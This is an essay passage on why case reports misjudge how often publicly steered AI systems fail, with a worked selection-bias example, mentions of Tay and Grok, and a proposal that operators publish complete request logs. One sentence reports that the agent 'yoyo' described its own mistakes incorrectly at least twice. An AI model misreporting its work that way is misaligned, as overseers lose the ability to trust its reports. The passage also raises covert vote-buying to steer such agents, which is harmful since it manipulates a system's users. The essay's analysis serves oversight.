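Case reports can establish that something is possible and sometimes how it happened, but they can't give a failure rate, because uneventful systems are less likely to be reported. Suppose the public steers 1,000 systems and 50 go badly wrong, a failure rate of 5%. If half of those failures become news, along with 1% of the other systems, readers will hear about roughly 35 systems, and more than 70% of those will be failures.

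Counting scandals probably also misses successful manipulation and exaggerates how often public steering goes visibly wrong. Tay and Grok failed in public, in language any reader could recognise as wrong. If a company bought votes for its own package, the result would be less obvious.

The people telling these stories also have something at stake. Max's project depended on attention, which drama attracts. The companies had logs that nobody else could see, and reasons to prefer some explanations to others. yoyo's journal is unusually frank, but yoyo chooses what to include and has described its own mistakes incorrectly at least twice.

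Projects like yoyo and The Board could supply better evidence with little extra work, because they already store most of the data. An operator could publish a list of every request, including the dull ones and the ones the agent turned down. For each request, the list would show who made it, how many votes it had at the time of selection, whether the agent accepted it, and whether the change was still in place three months later.
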